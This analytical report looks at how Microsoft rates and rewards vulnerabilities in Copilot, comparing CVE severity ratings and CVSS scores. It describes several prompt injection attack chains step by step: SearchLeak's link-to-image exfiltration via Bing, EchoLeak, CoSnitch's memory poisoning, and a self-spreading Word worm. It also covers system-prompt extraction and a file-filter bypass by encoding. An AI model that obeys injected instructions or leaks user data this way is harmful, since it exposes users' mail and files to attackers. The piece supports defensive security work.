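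The requirement of a reliable proof of concept could be hard to meet for AI flaws. A web exploit generally works every time under the right conditions, but a prompt injection may fail most of the time. The root cause is also hard to identify. An outsider can show that Copilot followed a hidden instruction but can't inspect the model to find out why, and may only be able to say that language models do this. Microsoft's phrase "to the extent possible" leaves room for such an answer. The rule is only weeks old, so it is not yet clear how strictly Microsoft's staff will interpret the rest of it.

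Microsoft said it wanted to spend less time asking researchers for missing information. The volume of reports had probably made this more urgent. ITPro's *Microsoft forks out record-breaking sums with expanded bug bounty program* mentions a notable increase in submissions in the first half of 2026, and eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Bug Bounty Payouts Reach $20 Million as Researcher Participation Surges* (2026) attributes it to AI. Microsoft's *Bounty Program Guidelines*, updated on 20 November 2026, require researchers to verify their findings, including anything an AI tool wrote, before submitting them. Microsoft may suspend people who submit many reports that no human has checked.

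Under the guidelines, researchers forfeit the bounty if they impose a deadline for the fix, and they must withhold detailed exploit code for 30 days after the fix. Anyone who thinks MSRC got the severity or the amount wrong can ask for one re-review within 30 days of the decision, and the result is final.

### What Microsoft has paid out

Across all its bounty programs, Microsoft paid more than $20 million to 562 researchers for 2,531 eligible reports in the year to June 2026. The year before, it paid $17 million to 344 researchers. Digitpatrox's *Microsoft pays record $17 million in bounties over the last 12 months* lists 1,469 eligible reports for that earlier year. Reports rose by about 72 percent and payments by about 18 percent, so the average award fell from roughly $11,600 to $7,900. The average per researcher fell from $49,000 to about $35,000, according to eSecurity Planet, which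 suggests that AI tools have brought in more people with simpler findings. Wider eligibility may also have lowered the averages, since In Scope by Default had added more than 300 reports for a little over $800,000, or less than $2,700 each.

Microsoft's top award for a prompt injection, $8,000, is about the average it pays for an eligible report of any kind. A few very large awards pull that average up, the largest in the year being $200,000.

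Zero Day Quest accounted for $2.3 million of the $20 million. The 2026 edition began with an open research challenge from August to October 2025, in which Microsoft (2025) added 50 percent to the awards for Critical flaws in Copilot and several other product lines. If the award for a Critical prompt injection had already dropped to $8,000, the bonus raised it to $12,000. Microsoft then invited up to 45 researchers to a live event at its Redmond headquarters in the spring. The competition produced nearly 700 reports. The year before, it produced more than 600 and paid $1.6 million. SecurityWeek counted more than 80 high-impact vulnerabilities in cloud and AI products and put the prize pool at $5 million, so more than half of the money went unclaimed. The examples of critical findings in SC Media's *Microsoft awards $2.3 million in Zero Day Quest hacking contest* are all conventional kinds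 of flaw: exposed credentials, chains of server-side request forgery and access across customers' accounts.

Microsoft has not published separate bounty figures for AI flaws. Its annual totals combine Copilot with Windows, Azure, Xbox and other products, and its results for Zero Day Quest combine AI with cloud services. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many prompt injections the company has paid for since 2023, or whether researchers reported fewer after the payout for them fell.

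## Do the ratings hold up in real cases?

When Microsoft gives a Copilot vulnerability a CVE, it publishes a short record with a severity level and a CVSS score. In the records compared here, zero-click flaws have the severity level that the AI bug bar suggests, but flaws that need a click often have a higher level than it suggests.

### SearchLeak

The security company Varonis gave the name SearchLeak to an attack on the search function of Microsoft 365 Copilot. The victim had to click one link. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes three weaknesses, each of which the attack needed:

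- The link led to a genuine Microsoft address and carried a search query. Copilot treated the query as instructions, so whoever wrote the link could tell Copilot to search the victim's mailbox and put what it found into the address of an image.
- Microsoft had a safeguard that turned such output into harmless text, but it took effect only once Copilot had finished its answer. The browser displayed the answer as it arrived, and had already requested the image by then.
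- The page could load images only from approved sites, and Bing was one of them. Bing's image search fetches whatever picture address it receives, so it passed the request on to the attacker's server with the stolen data inside.

The attacker could reach whatever the victim could, including login codes in recent emails, meeting notes and company files. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, and there is no evidence that anyone used it in real attacks.

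Under the AI table's click test, SearchLeak should be rated Important. But Microsoft rated it Critical in *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), its record for CVE-2026-42824, published on 4 June. The same record lists a CVSS score of 6.5, which is medium.

### What a click is worth

CVSS version 3.1 turns a set of judgements about a flaw into numbers and combines them. Four of the judgements concern how easy the attack is. For SearchLeak, Microsoft's answers were that the attacker works over a network (0.85), that the attack is not complex (0.77), that the attacker needs no account (0.85) and that a user has to do something (0.62). Multiplied together with a fixed constant, they give the exploitability:

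8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.62 = 2.835

The rest concerns the damage. SearchLeak exposes confidential data, which has a weight of 0.56, but doesn't alter data or take the service down, so those two terms are zero:

6.42 × 0.56 = 3.595

The sum is 6.430, which CVSS rounds up to the next tenth, 6.5. If no user had to do anything, the 0.62 would become 0.85, raising exploitability to 3.887 and the sum to 7.482, which rounds up to 7.5. The click alone therefore lowers the score by a full point and the rating from high to medium.

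News reports disagreed about whether anyone had given SearchLeak the higher score. The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw* (2026) reported 6.5 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), the US government's catalogue of CVEs. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* disputed this and gave 6.5 for both. The change history on *CVE-2026-42824* (2026), a page from the vulnerability tracker CVEFeed, supports The Hacker News. Microsoft's original entry of 4 June includes the user interaction. An "initial analysis" added on 8 June, apparently by NVD staff, differs only in leaving out the user interaction, which raises the score to 7.5.

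That second assessment is hard to reconcile with an attack that starts with a click. The staff may have had little information, since Microsoft's public description is one sentence long and leaves out how the attack begins.

### Six records side by side

| Vulnerability | User interaction | Level the AI table suggests | Microsoft's level | CVSS score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) | None | Critical | Critical | 9.3 |
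| CVE-2026-26129 | None | Critical | Critical | 7.5 |
| CVE-2026-26133 | Required | Important | Important | 7.1 |
| SearchLeak (CVE-2026-42824) | Required | Important | Critical | 6.5 |
| CVE-2026-42827 | Required | Important | Critical | 6.5 |
| CVE-2026-24299 | Required | Important | Critical | 5.3 |

Aim Security, an AI security research company, disclosed EchoLeak, one of the two zero-click flaws, in June 2025. An attacker sent the victim content with hidden instructions, and Copilot followed them when it later processed that content. Microsoft rated EchoLeak Critical, according to TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*. The other flaw was in Copilot's Business Chat. Microsoft's *CVE-2026-26129 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* credits a Microsoft employee, Estevam Arantes, with finding it.

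The two scores are nearly two points apart, although both flaws let an outsider take data from Microsoft 365 Copilot without a click. According to the scoring details in Lutra Security's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), Microsoft judged that EchoLeak also let the attacker alter some data, which by itself would raise a score of 7.5 to 8.2. The rest of the gap comes from Microsoft's judgment that the damage reached beyond the vulnerable component. Both flaws are rated "Critical", so the rating doesn't show this difference, though the gap may reflect a change in Microsoft's scoring habits between the two cases more than a difference in danger.

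CVE-2026-26133 needed user interaction, so the table suggests a rating of Important, and GCVE's copy of Microsoft's record, *MSRC_CVE-2026-26133* (2026), lists that rating. But its CVSS score is higher than SearchLeak's, because Microsoft again judged that the attacker could alter some data. A company that sorts its work by CVSS score would therefore put this flaw ahead of SearchLeak, which Microsoft rated Critical.

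At least two other flaws follow the same pattern as SearchLeak, which suggests its rating wasn't a slip. According to STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-24299* (2026), Microsoft rated that flaw Critical even though it needed user interaction and the attack was complex. The evidence on CVE-2026-42827 conflicts. STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-42827* (2026) lists a score of 7.5 with no user interaction, while Exploit Intel's *CVE-2026-42827* (2026) lists 6.5 with interaction required. The lower score is probably Microsoft's own, because STAR Labs also lists an adjusted score of 5.7. CVSS reduces the base score when there is an official fix and no proven exploit, which would lower 6.5 to 5.7 but 7.5 only to 6.5.

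Microsoft classified both flaws as command injection, as it did SearchLeak, but its public descriptions are too short to show how either attack worked. Some of what CVSS counts as user interaction might be ordinary use of the assistant, which the AI table seems to allow in a zero-click attack. That can't explain SearchLeak, because the victim had to open a stranger's link.

### Why Critical?

Microsoft's record for SearchLeak does not include a reason for the rating, so the explanations that follow are inferences.

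Microsoft may have used its discretion. It calls the AI ratings guidelines and also considers ease of exploitation. SearchLeak was easy to exploit, since people have little reason to distrust a link to microsoft.com and email filters tend to let such links through. Microsoft's older sample bug bar also leaves room for discretion, since the need for user interaction "may" reduce a Critical server flaw to Important. However, ease of exploitation can't explain the Critical rating for CVE-2026-24299, because Microsoft scored that attack as complex.

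A better explanation is that MSRC used the severity table for online services. In Microsoft's version of that table, customer data is Highly Confidential, and flaws that expose it can be Critical. The examples include command injection, making a server send requests for the attacker, and tampering with web request parameters. SearchLeak involved something close to all three. The table's Critical example for cross-site scripting requires that the victim do nothing, but the examples for these other flaws don't, so needing a click would not affect the rating.

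This fits SearchLeak well but makes CVE-2026-26133 harder to explain. Action1's *CVE-2026-26133* lists that flaw as command injection too, and the flaw also exposed information from Microsoft 365 Copilot. If the online services table made SearchLeak Critical, it isn't obvious why CVE-2026-26133 was only Important. The data it could expose may have been less sensitive, or different staff may have used different tables.

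Microsoft's policy on cloud services explains part of the pattern. In June 2024, the company announced that it would publish CVEs for critical vulnerabilities in its cloud services even when customers had nothing to install. SearchLeak's record links to that announcement and describes the purpose of the CVE as "further transparency". A cloud flaw rated Important might never get a public record. But users needed to hear about CVE-2026-26133 whatever its severity, because they had to update the affected software. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-26133* (2026) shows that the flaw affected phone apps and mobile versions of the Edge browser.

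Microsoft may therefore have rated many one-click cloud flaws Important and published none of them, so the table above doesn't show that it ignores the click test three times out of four. But the policy only determines which flaws become public. It doesn't explain why SearchLeak was rated Critical, unless staff raised the rating in order to publish the case, and there is no evidence that they did.

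The online services table seems the most likely reason for SearchLeak's rating, and the cloud policy would keep cases with a different result out of view. Whatever the reason, a researcher using the AI table would have predicted the wrong level.

### The dispute over John Russell's reports

In January 2026 the security engineer John Russell published four findings about Copilot that Microsoft had declined to treat as vulnerabilities. According to a summary by the IT company TecnetOne, Russell had used direct and indirect prompt injection to make Copilot reveal its system prompt. He had also bypassed its limits on file types by encoding a forbidden file as plain text, uploading the text and having Copilot rebuild the file, and had run commands in the isolated Linux environment that Copilot uses. According to the blog HackingPassion, Microsoft closed the cases, saying they "do not qualify as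 security vulnerabilities".

Russell's best argument was that Anthropic's assistant Claude, he said, refused the inputs that Copilot accepted. If so, Microsoft can't attribute the behaviour to a limitation that all language models share, because another company had found a way to check for it. His strongest example is the file upload. Microsoft had decided that Copilot should not accept certain files, but a well-known encoding got them past the filter. In ordinary software, many engineers would call a filter that fails so easily broken, even before anyone had found a harmful use for the gap.

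Microsoft answered that it had assessed the reports against its published bug bar. It said Russell had not crossed a security boundary, because the effects stayed within the user's own session and he had not gained access to anyone else's data or any additional privileges. This argument is particularly strong for the Linux commands, because an isolated environment is meant to let code run without doing damage, and the vulnerability would be a way out of it. On system prompts, TecnetOne cites OWASP, which takes a similar view to Microsoft's that the danger lies in what a prompt contains or protects.

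Under its published criteria, Microsoft was right to decline the reports. Russell's comparison with Claude shows that Copilot could be stricter, but not that its laxity harmed anyone. The criteria may, however, lead Microsoft to turn away reports about weaknesses that become dangerous later. Varonis wrote that each weakness in SearchLeak might have seemed manageable by itself. One of them, which made the rest of the attack possible, was that a link could make Copilot follow a stranger's instructions. If someone had reported only that weakness, it would have had no severity level in the AI table, because without a way to get data out, an attacker could only influence the output.

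### Fixing a case and fixing a class

SearchLeak also shows why Microsoft would want to handle AI flaws as software bugs. Varonis could demonstrate the harm by showing that an email ended up on the wrong server, without settling whether a language model ought to obey text in a link. Microsoft's engineers could intervene at several points, and two of the three weaknesses were of kinds that web developers have dealt with for more than a decade. Varonis recommends making output safe when the browser displays it and reviewing approved sites that fetch URLs for strangers. Either measure would have broken this attack chain, even if Copilot had still obeyed the text in the link.

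Microsoft already relies on blocking the ways that data can leave, but SearchLeak got past two such blocks. The safeguard on Copilot's output acted too late, and the list of approved image sites included one that would forward the request. Blocking these routes is a reasonable strategy, but it requires Microsoft to find every one across a large collection of connected services, including some, such as Bing, that other teams built for other purposes.

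Varonis' *Reprompt* (2026) describes an earlier attack on the consumer version of Copilot that began the same way, with a single click on a Microsoft link that started a hidden prompt and sent out personal data. Varonis reported the flaw in August 2025, and Microsoft patched it in January 2026. The researcher Dolev Taler (2026) noted in *Reprompt* that the attack did not affect the enterprise version. He later found SearchLeak in that version, and Varonis wrote that its researchers were surprised the technique worked despite the additional protections for companies.

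A third attack, CoSnitch, got into the consumer Copilot the same way. According to Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026), Varonis reported it in December 2025 and Microsoft patched it about eight months later, on 18 August 2026. The researchers had asked Copilot why a link couldn't make a prompt run by itself, and in its explanation Copilot mentioned an undocumented setting that made this possible. That answer harmed nobody by itself, much like the leaks that Russell reported, but it gave the researchers the first step of an attack that could read a victim's connected Gmail account.

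CoSnitch also let a web page plant instructions in Copilot's long-term memory, where they would stay until the user deleted them, even after a password change. The AI table has no row for this kind of persistence. Planting a memory might count as a privileged action on the victim's behalf. It might also count only as influencing later answers, which has no severity level. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* reports a CVSS score of 8.8 for the whole chain, so outsiders can't tell how Microsoft would have rated the memory flaw alone.

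Businesses already use the technique. Microsoft found that 31 companies had hidden more than 50 different prompts behind "Summarize with AI" buttons, telling assistants to remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it first. Microsoft says it keeps adding protections to Copilot and that several reported behaviours no longer work.

*Microsoft Copilot's 'Word worm' still works 144 days after disclosure* (Constantin, 2026) describes a case that fits the table even less well. Hidden instructions in a Word document made Microsoft 365 Copilot change the figures in a report and copy the instructions into the finished file, which could then infect the next document. Two fixes from Microsoft had not closed the underlying flaw. No data leaves the company in this attack, so unless changing a document counts as a privileged action, the AI table would treat the attack as influence over output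 and give it no severity level. In ordinary software, by contrast, a self-spreading worm is the classic example of a Critical flaw.

New cases continue to appear. On 5 December 2026, *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported three similar methods of stealing data, together called ReLeak.

Cross-site scripting, a common web flaw, has also persisted through decades of individual fixes. But web developers can dependably prevent most cases by marking untrusted text so that the browser can't run it as code. There is no equally dependable way to mark text so that a language model reads it without obeying it. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* notes that AI flaws often exploit probabilistic systems, which makes them harder to classify, report and fix. A CVE marked as fully mitigated is therefore good evidence that one attack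 has stopped working, but weaker evidence that the next attack of the same type will fail.

### A scale for jailbreaks

Microsoft deliberately leaves jailbreaks without a severity level. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed a severity framework for them, with Microsoft among its partners.

Microsoft already uses factors that could support such a scale. To decide whether a content report is in scope, it looks at how deep the model's response goes and whether the information is available elsewhere. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material, the output has to include information that the public can't readily get. For other malicious uses, it has to reduce the effort, expertise or resources needed to do harm. Microsoft says there are no ratings "at this stage" and that reports will help shape later versions of the bug bar.

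These considerations measure how much a model adds to what a malicious person could already do. By that standard, a jailbreak that produces lock-picking instructions would rank low, since these are easy to find, while one that solves a difficult step in making a nerve agent would rank very high.

Rating jailbreaks would also require different evidence. An engineer can check a server log to see whether an email has left a test account. But MSRC would need a chemist, probably one with permission to handle dangerous information, to judge whether the chemistry in a model's answer would work and whether it goes beyond what is in a library.
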